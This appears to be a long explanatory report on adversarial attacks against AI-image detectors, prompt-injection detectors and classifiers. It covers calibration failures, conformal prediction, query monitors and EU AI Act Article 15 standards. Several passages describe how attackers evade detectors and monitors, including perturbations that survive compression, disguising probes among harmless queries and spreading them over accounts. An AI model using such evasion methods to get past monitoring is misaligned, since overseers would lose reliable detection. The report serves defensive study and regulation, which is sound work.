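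Image generators can leave faint pixel patterns that cameras don't produce. A detector can learn to recognise these patterns, but it can also learn differences that have nothing to do with AI. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) notes that GenImage, a standard collection, has a compression bias, and corrects for it by compressing all the generated images identically. Without that correction, a detector could score well by recognising how a file had been saved.

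Social media platforms resize and compress uploaded images, which can erase the traces that generators leave. Suppose a generator makes neighbouring pixels alternately two steps too bright and two steps too dark. Halving the image by averaging neighbours removes this pattern. JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns and rounds their strengths, the fine ones most heavily. If it rounds to multiples of 10, a pattern with a strength of 4 becomes zero. In both cases, the picture looks the same to a person.

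### An attack that survives the platform

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested whether an attacker could fool a detector with changes that survive this processing. They trained two detectors, one based on CLIP and the other on ResNet-18, a small, ordinary image classifier.

The team fine-tuned the ResNet-18 network but trained only the final layer of the CLIP detector. The photographs came from STL-10, a research collection. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, made the 1,000 AI images from ten prompts for scenes such as streets, wildlife and protests.

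For each AI image, the team used PGD to look for a change that would make the detector call it a photograph, while simulating resizing, compression and screenshots. Each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, and only within a band at the top or bottom of the image, covering 22% of its height, where meme captions often go. The team thought the changes were subtle but didn't test whether people noticed them. The table shows the CLIP detector's results with the band at the bottom.

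| Test | AUROC | Accuracy | AI images passed as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.996 | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| A separate change for each image | 0.705 | 88.5% | 78.0% |
| One change shared by all images | 0.923 | 82.5% | 34.5% |

The accuracy of 88.5% can't be right, because half the images were AI-made and missing 78% of them would reduce accuracy to about 61%. The paper also gives a second set of results for what seems to be the same attack, with an AUROC of 0.938 and 35.6% of AI images passed as real. These figures are so close to those in the last row that they may belong to the shared change. Either way, the attacks raised the share of AI images that got through from a few per cent to at least a third.

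The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.167 to 0.251 with the band at the bottom and to 0.237 with the band at the top. If these figures are also for the CLIP detector, most of the error before the attack must have been underconfidence, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers, which was then 0.03. Budhkar and colleagues found that the detector was overconfident in its mistakes under attack. The ECE ignores the direction of an error, so its rise understates the change for a moderator, who would get confident wrong answers instead of hesitant right ones.

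The attack used the detector's gradients. The team tested only one generator and simulated the platforms. The near-perfect results without an attack may also be too favourable. STL-10 photographs are only 96 pixels wide, and the team resized all images to 224 pixels, so a detector could have recognised many photographs by their blur.

### Images that people really shared

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,975 images that people shared in 2024 and suspected of being AI-made. The images came from posts that X users had flagged and from TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Trained labellers traced the sources, looked for signs of manipulation and discarded unclear cases. Three open-source detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on their creators' test data, but only 0.52 to 0.56 on these images. One detector caught 99.9% of the fakes because it flagged almost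 every image.

The best commercial detector caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of its flags were right. But about 63% of the images were fake, so its precision was much higher than it would be on a platform where fakes are rare. At the implied false-positive rate of about 1.2%, only around four in ten flags would be right if 1% of images were fake.

Detectors still perform poorly. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images from news reports, fact-checks and social media, along with 638 photographs of similar subjects. Ten dedicated image detectors averaged 58% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Six vision-language models specialised in spotting fakes averaged 60%, and eight general-purpose ones averaged 73%. The table shows four of the dedicated detectors.

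| Detector | Balanced accuracy, eight older benchmarks | Balanced accuracy, new images | AI images caught | Photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-518 | 95.0% | 60.6% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| OmniAID | 91.0% | 62.5% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| B-Free | 86.9% | 66.6% | 36.3% | 3.1% |
| PGC | 76.2% | 50.5% | 15.5% | 14.6% |

The AUROC of all ten dedicated detectors fell too, so a badly placed threshold doesn't explain the drop. The older benchmarks contain a different kind of image. The creators of one of them, WildRF, searched social media for hashtags such as #midjourney and #nofilter, according to *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026). People who tag an image with the name of a generator usually aren't trying to deceive anyone. PE-518 had a balanced accuracy of 99.4% on WildRF, but Yu and colleagues had also trained it on other WildRF images.

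Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. In 17 of 20 such pairs of original and edited pictures, most systems accepted both.

The best system, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. General-purpose models like this one can use knowledge of events and read captions and watermarks. When the team cropped 126 posts to show only the picture, the share of fakes these models caught fell by 12.8 percentage points on average, while the share caught by dedicated detectors rose by 5 points.

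Both collections probably contain harder cases than a random sample of uploads. TrueMedia.org's users often submitted images they couldn't judge, and Yu's team needed images with a documented origin. The results still matter for platforms that act on detector scores. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026), the developers' account of a deployed detector, reports 86% accuracy on Chameleon, a set of realistic images. Three systems in Yu's study had over 90% balanced accuracy on Chameleon but only 56% to 63% on the new images.

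That platform checks millions of posts a day and makes creators who post a lot of AI content less visible to new and occasional users, unless their posts attract high engagement. Judging creators on many posts averages out random errors, but it doesn't help a photographer whose style the detector repeatedly mistakes for AI. The developers report that views by occasional users rose by 0.21%, which doesn't show whether the system demoted the right creators.

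### How a pooled score hides confident misses

A platform could check its detector's confidence by computing one ECE over all inputs, but this figure can be low even when the detector is badly wrong about attacks. Suppose a detector gives 95 harmless inputs a 0.02 probability of being an attack and gives five real attacks a probability of 0.10. The gap is 0.02 for each harmless input and 0.9 for each attack, so the average is

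(95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.9) / 100 = 0.064

Binning can hide even more. If all 100 scores fall into one bin, the mean stated probability is 0.024 and the actual share of attacks is 0.05, so the ECE is only 0.026.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) measured this effect in detectors that screen text for malicious instructions before a language model reads it. One version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 scored 60 documents that contained such instructions and 778 harmless ones. Its calibration error was only 0.062 across all 838 documents. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 0.907, so the average probability it gave to an attack was just 0.093.

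Attacks made up only 7% of the documents, so even an error of 0.907 on all of them could add at most 60 × 0.907 / 838 = 0.065 to the pooled error. Biswas proves that m confident misses among N inputs add at most m/N, so rarer attacks affect the pooled error less.

The practical harm depends on how an operator uses the scores. Biswas set the threshold at 0.004, based on harmless prompts from another collection, and the detector still caught 47 of the 60 attacks. A threshold of 0.5 would have caught at most 11, because 12 scores of 0.5 or higher would have raised the average score above 0.093.

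Calibration is usually measured across all documents, but this error is measured only on attacks. Because 7% of the documents here are attacks, a detector that gave every document a probability of 7% would be perfectly calibrated, yet its error on attacks would be 0.93. The error of 0.907 therefore shows that the detector gave attacks very low probabilities, but it doesn't show that those probabilities disagreed with the actual frequencies. An operator needs both the pooled error and the error on attacks, because a detector can have a low pooled error without recognising attacks.

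An attack on an image detector may also barely change the ECE if few images are altered. Half of the images in Budhkar's test set were AI-generated, so the attack visibly changed the ECE. If attackers had altered 1% of the images on a platform, the same attack could have changed the ECE by at most 0.02.

### Confidence under distribution shift

Confidence can also become unreliable when images are merely blurred or noisy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of intensity. They also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing more and more of its input categories with random ones. As the distortion or randomness increased, accuracy fell and confidence scores became less reliable with every method they tried.

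The team compared an ordinary network with several repairs. One was temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen on undistorted data. Another was dropout, which runs the network many times with different random parts switched off and averages the results. A third was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points. The table shows the median ECE across the shifted data sets and, for ImageNet, the 75th percentile as well.

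| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ImageNet, worst quarter above | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling helped on images, but much less than an ensemble when the distortion was severe. Ensembles probably do well on images because separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which lowers their average confidence. The computing an ensemble needs grows in proportion to its number of networks, although Ovadia and colleagues found that five were enough for most of the benefit. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made calibration worse, and an ensemble didn't improve the ECE.

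### Attacks that leave the answer unchanged

An attacker can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, altered images so that a classifier kept the same label but became more or less confident in it. Their most damaging attack raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones. If the classifier has K classes and a share q of its answers is right, a perfect attack of this kind would produce an ECE of

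(1 − q) · 1 + q · (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

The first term comes from wrong answers given with full confidence, and the second from right answers whose confidence has fallen almost to 1/K, the lowest possible value for the leading class.

The real attacks fell short of this limit but still made calibration much worse. On CIFAR-100, they raised a ResNet's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.052 to 0.606, while its accuracy stayed at 88.1%. On a set of German traffic signs, ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.419 and accuracy stayed at 97.2%. The attacks were black-box and used a median of about 42 queries per image on CIFAR-100 and 102 on the traffic signs.

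A company that monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack, but any process that relies on confidence could fail. Average confidence on traffic signs fell from 98% to 60%. A system that sent every image below 90% confidence to a human reviewer would now send at least a third of all images, and nearly all of those would be correctly classified. The few misclassified images would be harder to find because the attack had raised their confidence.

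Obadinma and colleagues also tested three existing methods for detecting adversarial images. On CIFAR-100, one had an AUROC of 1.00 against an ordinary black-box attack but only 0.72 against the most damaging confidence attack. It did better on traffic signs, where it had an AUROC of 0.99 against the white-box version.

Known defences give only partial protection. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that an attack could still raise an adversarially trained model's ECE from 9.03% to 13.54%. Ensembles coped best with blur and noise, but they are vulnerable too. Obadinma's team attacked one member of a two-network ensemble and raised the whole ensemble's ECE from 0.028 to 0.091.

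### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers and guarantees that the set will contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, called the coverage. It does this without relying on the model's own confidence.

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. It uses a score s(x, y) that is higher the worse answer y fits input x, for instance one minus the probability that the model gives to y. It sorts the scores of the n right answers and takes as its cut-off q the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of misses allowed. For a new input x, the set is

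C(x) = { every y with s(x, y) ≤ q }

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new input is exchangeable with the 99 examples, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally probable, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. The right answer therefore has a 90% chance of scoring among the lowest 90, which would put it in the set. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model produces larger sets.

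Suppose q is 0.85 for an image detector, so the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with a 0.95 probability of being AI-made gets a single answer. One with a 0.60 probability gets both answers, and the platform can pass it to a person.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so it can hide failures on rare kinds of input, just as a pooled ECE can. If 5% of uploads are AI-made, the sets could leave out the right answer for all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall.

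An attacker breaks the assumption of exchangeability by looking for an input whose right answer gets an unusually high score, rather than picking one at random. If the detector gives an AI image a 70% probability of being AI-made, the right answer scores 0.30, below the cut-off of 0.85. If the attacker alters the image so that the probability falls to 5%, the score rises to 0.95 and the set contains only "photograph". *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) shows coverage breaking down in this way when researchers calibrate on clean images and test on attacked ones.

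### What robust sets cost

A robust prediction set allows for someone having altered the input image by up to a known limit. It includes every answer that would score below the cut-off for at least one image within that limit of the input. The original image is one of these, so the robust set contains every answer in the original's ordinary set. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that the coverage guarantee therefore still holds for the altered image.

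The sets have to grow to make this possible. Suppose a model gives six classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.14, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02. If the ordinary set includes classes with a probability of at least 0.15, it contains one class. If an attacker could change any probability by up to 0.10, the robust set must include every class with at least 0.05, so it contains five.

*Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) tested an earlier robust method, which returned an average of about 30 of the 100 classes on CIFAR-100 and 60 of the 1,000 on ImageNet. Sets this large are of limited use to a person trying to identify an image. The paper's own method removed about 20 classes from these sets, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers most changes within the budget and not the worst ones.

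Making the model more robust doesn't reliably solve the problem. *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found that ordinary classifiers under strong attack kept high coverage only because their prediction sets contained nearly every class. Two refinements of adversarial training improved accuracy under attack but often made the sets larger. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), however, reports that adversarial training made the sets smaller.

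A user who needs small prediction sets can instead keep the ordinary ones and calculate a limit on how far their coverage can fall under attack. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) computes this limit efficiently for every perturbation budget at once, using networks whose output can change only by a limited amount for a given change in the input.

An AI-image detector has only two possible answers, so a larger prediction set must contain both. Making the detector robust therefore increases the share of images on which it gives no verdict. The guarantee also covers only changes within the chosen budget, so it doesn't protect against a new image generator whose pictures differ from all the calibration examples.

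## Design practice and legal duties

Robust training, certificates and larger prediction sets all limit the harm from attacks, but each reduces accuracy, adds computing time or makes answers less definite, and none covers every attack. In the 2025 edition of its taxonomy, AI 100-2, NIST names three kinds of defence against adversarial examples that have held up: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which tries to prove that no allowed change to an input alters the network's answer. All three reduce accuracy or require a lot of extra computing, and formal verification doesn't yet scale to very large networks. NIST considers it an open problem to build a model that resists evasion and keeps its accuracy.

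The taxonomy also notes that many tasks still have no machine-learning method with provable security, so researchers design defences case by case and often get them wrong. For language models that read untrusted text, it suggests that designers should assume prompt injection can succeed and restrict what the model can do. Designers who follow this advice accept that the model will sometimes fail and rely on the rest of the product to catch or contain the failure. Tekeste and colleagues similarly call robustness a property of the model and safety a property of the system.

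### Judging the model as part of a system

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers test defences under conditions that favour attackers too much. In the usual test, the attacker may query the model without limit, while the defender gets only one attempt and must protect the model in isolation. All 31 evasion defences in an IBM toolkit for testing AI security either change the model or filter its inputs. A company that runs a model can also limit queries, block accounts and investigate odd behaviour.

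Their main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital employee who wants to open a patient's records without alerting a model that looks for suspicious access. The attack requires full knowledge of the model, which doctors and nurses would not normally have, and a large part of the access log. Knowing 30% of the log would mean knowing about 24,700 requests a week, while a doctor who works every day sees about 140 patients in that time. An employee with help from the IT department could get all this, but could then bypass the model altogether.

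Eykholt and colleagues also looked at documented cases and found that the attackers usually began by collecting information the company could have withheld. For instance, the email security company Proofpoint attached its model's scores to the headers of the messages it scanned. Security researchers trained a copy of the model on these scores, then used the copy to design messages that evaded the original. Proofpoint could have made this harder by removing the scores from the headers, without changing the model.

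The team tested such a protection by putting a monitor in front of an image classifier. Many attacks send a long series of nearly identical images, so the monitor raises an alarm when a query closely resembles a recent one. An attack succeeds only if it fools the classifier before triggering the alarm. The table shows results for one of the monitors, Blacklight, in 100 trials of each kind. The Square attack is a black-box method that works from the model's scores.

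| Attack | Classifier's training | Successes without the monitor | Successes with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Ordinary | 100 | 41 |
| PGD | Adversarial | 100 | 7 |
| Square | Ordinary | 100 | 24 |
| Square | Adversarial | 100 | 13 |

Adversarial training alone stopped none of these attacks, because the attacker could keep trying until he succeeded. But it raised the average number of queries that PGD needed from about 7 to 21, which gave the monitor more chances to detect the attack. As a result, the two protections together stopped 93 of the 100 PGD attacks, while the monitor alone stopped 59.

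The 100 successes against the adversarially trained classifier are hard to reconcile with the team's other test, in which the classifier was still 51.6% accurate under PGD and 81.3% accurate under the Square attack with the same perturbation budget. Each new round may have started from the last altered image, so that the total change exceeded the budget. If so, the trials made the classifier look easier to fool than it was.

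The attacker in the PGD rows is also unusual. PGD needs the model's gradients, and an attacker who has those probably has a copy of the model, which he can attack without sending the company any queries. An attacker can also build an adversarial example on a different model and rely on it transferring to the company's. Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model helps against an attacker who arrives with a finished adversarial example. Monitoring suits a service that runs on the company's own computers, but it does little for antivirus software or a car, which attackers can buy and study at home.

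### Testing the protections around the model

A monitor needs adaptive testing as much as a model does. Eykholt's team tested an attacker who suspects monitoring and hides his probes among harmless queries. Against the adversarially trained classifier, PGD's success rate rose from 7% to 25% at the highest level of disguise for which the paper gives figures. The team reports that with more disguise, the attack succeeds almost every time.

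The team argues that the disguise takes the attacker time and perhaps money, and that a wrong guess about the monitor exposes him. That is a fair defence of monitoring as a way to slow attackers down. But the result follows the same pattern as the image defences that failed in 2018. Also, only the first attacker has to learn how a monitor works, because he can sell or publish what he finds. A company that relies on a monitor should therefore report how well it performs against attackers with and without that knowledge, and how many additional queries the informed ones need.

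An attacker can also spread queries over several accounts. To catch this, the monitor has to compare each query with those of all users, and the more queries it compares, the more often two harmless queries will look alike.

Other parts of a product can make some attacks easier. If a car stores each sign it has detected, it is harder for an attacker to hide a real sign from it but easier to fool it with a false one. Testing the detector frame by frame could not reveal this, which supports Eykholt's case for testing whole systems but not the hope that whole systems are always safer.

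### When layers share a weakness

Builders often put several detectors in a row so that one catches what another misses. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they share a weakness and miss the same attacks, the second detector adds nothing and the pair still misses 10%. For detectors that miss shares m₁ and m₂,

share missed by both = m₁·m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

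where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m₁ = m₂ = 0.1, even a modest correlation of 0.3 raises the share from 1% to 3.7%.

A second detector adds false alarms of its own. Suppose each detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, and the product flags an input when either one does. If the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1.99%. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the share of flags that are correct falls from 48% to 33%, even in the best case, where the pair catches 99% of attacks.

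Liang and colleagues' test of seven AI-text detectors on essays by language learners also shows how much the detectors' errors overlapped. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%, so if the errors had been independent, all seven detectors would have wrongly flagged at most 0.613⁷, or 3.3%, of the essays. All seven flagged 19.8%, at least six times as many, so a teacher who treated their agreement as near-proof would have been wrong about one essay in five. The same calculation applies when detectors miss AI-written text.

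The errors probably overlapped because many of these detectors react to predictable wording. Image detectors also seem to miss many of the same images, since most of the edited photographs in Yu and colleagues' paired test got past a majority of the systems. Asking another language model for a second opinion has the same problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of benchmark results, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

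None of the tests that produced these overlaps included an attacker who knew about the layers. Such an attacker would search for an input that both detectors miss. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tried this against three combinations of defences, and their adaptive attacks beat all three with small changes to the images. Layers are more useful when they rely on different kinds of evidence. For example, disguising an essay's text can lower its score in two text detectors but doesn't change the document's editing history.

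### Declining to answer

A model can also abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person. The operator picks a confidence threshold t. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers at that threshold, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

coverage(t) = cases with confidence of at least t / all cases

risk(t) = wrong answers with confidence of at least t / cases with confidence of at least t

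A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every confidence threshold. Suppose a model handles 100 cases in five groups of 20, with confidences of nearly 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. It is well calibrated, so it gets 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 wrong in these groups. Now suppose an attacker turns ten of the 20 most confident answers into errors without lowering their confidence.

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Risk without the attack | Risk under the attack |
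|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100% | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 90% | 40% | 5% | 30% |
| 80% | 60% | 10% | 27% |
| 70% | 80% | 15% | 28% |
| 60% | 100% | 20% | 30% |

Without the attack, the operator can halve the risk by passing 40 of the 100 cases to people. Under the attack, the most cautious setting is the worst, since half of the answers it lets through are wrong. Abstention works only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Attackers can reverse that pattern, as Obadinma and colleagues did with their confidence attacks.

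The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A correction such as local recalibration can lower all the scores without changing their order. The operator can then see which threshold gives which risk, but the curve doesn't improve. Conformal prediction is another way to abstain, but its guarantee also fails if an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Human reviewers and automated advice

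Passing a case to a person helps only if the person catches the error. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether radiologists catch such errors in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of the last 40 wrong.

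| Radiologists' experience | Right category when the advice was right | Right category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. If a system made 50 errors in 1,000 cases, reviewers who corrected 45.5% of them would leave about 27, and those who corrected 19.8% would leave about 40. The readers also chose the wrong category in about 18% of the cases where the advice was right, so sending every case to a reviewer could add more errors than it removed. But neighbouring categories don't always lead to different treatment, so not all of these errors would have harmed a patient.

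The experiment was small and took place outside normal clinical work. Wrong advice was also far more common than it would be from a good product. The result therefore probably overstates how well human review works, since people have less reason to stay alert when the advice is nearly always right. A company can measure how often its own reviewers accept wrong advice by mixing cases with known answers and wrong advice into their ordinary work. It can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the model's.

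### What Article 15 requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, makes some of this practice a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system, and mentions the tendency to rely too much on its output. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* report that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The draft also treats several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so a provider can't escape the rules by splitting a product into parts. To that extent, the law covers the whole system and not only the model, which is also Eykholt's approach.

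Article 15 requires the system to maintain an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life.

Providers must declare the system's level of accuracy, and the metrics they used to determine it, in the instructions for use. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, for example with backups that take over when something fails. They must also protect it against outsiders who try to change its behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. The Act names adversarial examples, model evasion and tampering with the training data, and requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks where appropriate.

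The article doesn't specify a minimum accuracy, perturbation budget or threat model, and it doesn't mention calibration. Unless a standard made calibration one of the measures to declare, the provider of a sepsis model could declare an AUROC of 0.89 without disclosing that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

Article 15 also doesn't cover many of the systems in which researchers have measured these failures. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, judging credit and assisting surgery. A sepsis alert could count as high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the Act applies its high-risk rules directly to products such as medical devices, but leaves motor vehicles mostly to that sector's own laws. A spam filter or a Go program is not high-risk.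 A detector of AI-written essays is harder to classify, because the Act lists systems that watch for cheating during tests but doesn't mention homework.

### Standards that are still missing

The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the ten areas for these standards. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Without a cited standard, providers can still comply, but they have to argue for their own reading of "appropriate".

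By December 2026 the Commission had cited one standard, EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates the announcement to 19 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard covers the quality management system required by Article 17, meaning the provider's internal procedures. It gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

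The cybersecurity standard is a draft numbered prEN 18282, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The public could comment on it until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's page on the draft. The draft groups its measures against evasion under the five verbs of Article 15, from prevention to control. It also has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, on what testers should assume the attacker knows, and on acceptance criteria. A threat model covers the same points, so a strict final text could force providers to state one.

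The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits altered photographs better than malware with large amounts of added text. But it defines model evasion as any attack that changes the system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which would include a case like the Cylance bypass. According to the draft, nobody can remove all the risks, and following its guidance doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. When a technique isn't reasonably available, a provider may use another measure if it justifies the choice in its documentation.

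Work on accuracy and robustness is further behind. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, it began in May 2025 as Part 2 of a planned standard. *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists Part 2 as transparency and includes no part on accuracy or robustness. DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a new Part 4, on accuracy alone. An international series on testing the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029, is already available, but it doesn't carry the presumption of conformity unless a cited European standard adopts it.

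Builders who want guidance now can use a published European security standard, ETSI EN 304 223. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes it as a set of 13 principles that cover a system from design to retirement and include protection against indirect prompt injection. The Commission has not cited the standard for the AI Act, so following it is good practice but does not prove compliance with the Act.

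The choice of experts and the wording of these documents will largely determine what Article 15 means in practice. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, took up the question of how the documents are made. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records her request that the Commission make the process more open.

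### When the duties apply

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*, the EU delayed the duties because the standards weren't ready and several member states had not appointed authorities to enforce the rules. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its researchers updated on 21 October 2026, still lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

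Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though according to Mondaq it is unclear how this applies to public authorities. A hospital could therefore keep using an old risk model for years without the model's provider having to meet Article 15.

### Evidence for each failure

For most uses listed in the Act, the provider assesses its own system and keeps the documentation for the authorities. The value of that documentation depends on whether an outsider could find an error in it. The table lists what a convincing case would contain for each failure. The Act doesn't explicitly require most of this.

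| Failure | What the developer should show | What a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | A threat model, and results of adaptive attacks on the whole product by people who gain from breaking it | Whether the threat model fits the access that real attackers have, and whether new attacks succeed |
| Evaded detectors | True-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, on inputs newer than the training data, with the expected base rate | The same rates on a recent test set that the developer hasn't seen |
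| Miscalibrated confidence | Stated confidence against actual outcomes, for each site and important group of people | The same comparison from the product's logs and later outcomes |

Miscalibration is the easiest of the three problems to check for because the test doesn't require an attacker. If a product gave 400 answers with 90% confidence, an inspector who counts the correct ones can estimate its true accuracy at that confidence level to within about three percentage points. With 100 answers, the margin is about six. The inspector needs records of both the confidence scores and the outcomes. A provider can log the scores automatically, but outcomes are harder to get, particularly when a doctor has acted on an alert and changed the result.

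A detector's error rates are easy to compute, but they go out of date as the people it should catch change their methods. A regulator would have to collect new test inputs regularly and keep them secret, since a developer who knew them could train on them. The regulator should also fix the false-positive rate in advance, as a policy cap does, so that developers can't choose the threshold that makes their detector look best.

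An inspector can't confirm that a system is robust to adversarial inputs by repeating the developer's tests, because they show only that those particular attacks failed. The inspector can recalculate a mathematical certificate of robustness, but it applies only to small input changes of a specified kind. Otherwise the inspector has to commission new attacks, which requires skilled people and access to the product. The Act lets authorities demand documents and data, and in some circumstances the source code, so they could in principle give their testers white-box access.

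Article 15 requires only an appropriate level of protection, so a single successful attack would not by itself prove a breach, though it would disprove a claim that no attack within the threat model works. Once the Commission cites a cybersecurity standard, an authority would have to show that a provider who followed it had still done too little, and the draft standard already states that some attacks will succeed.
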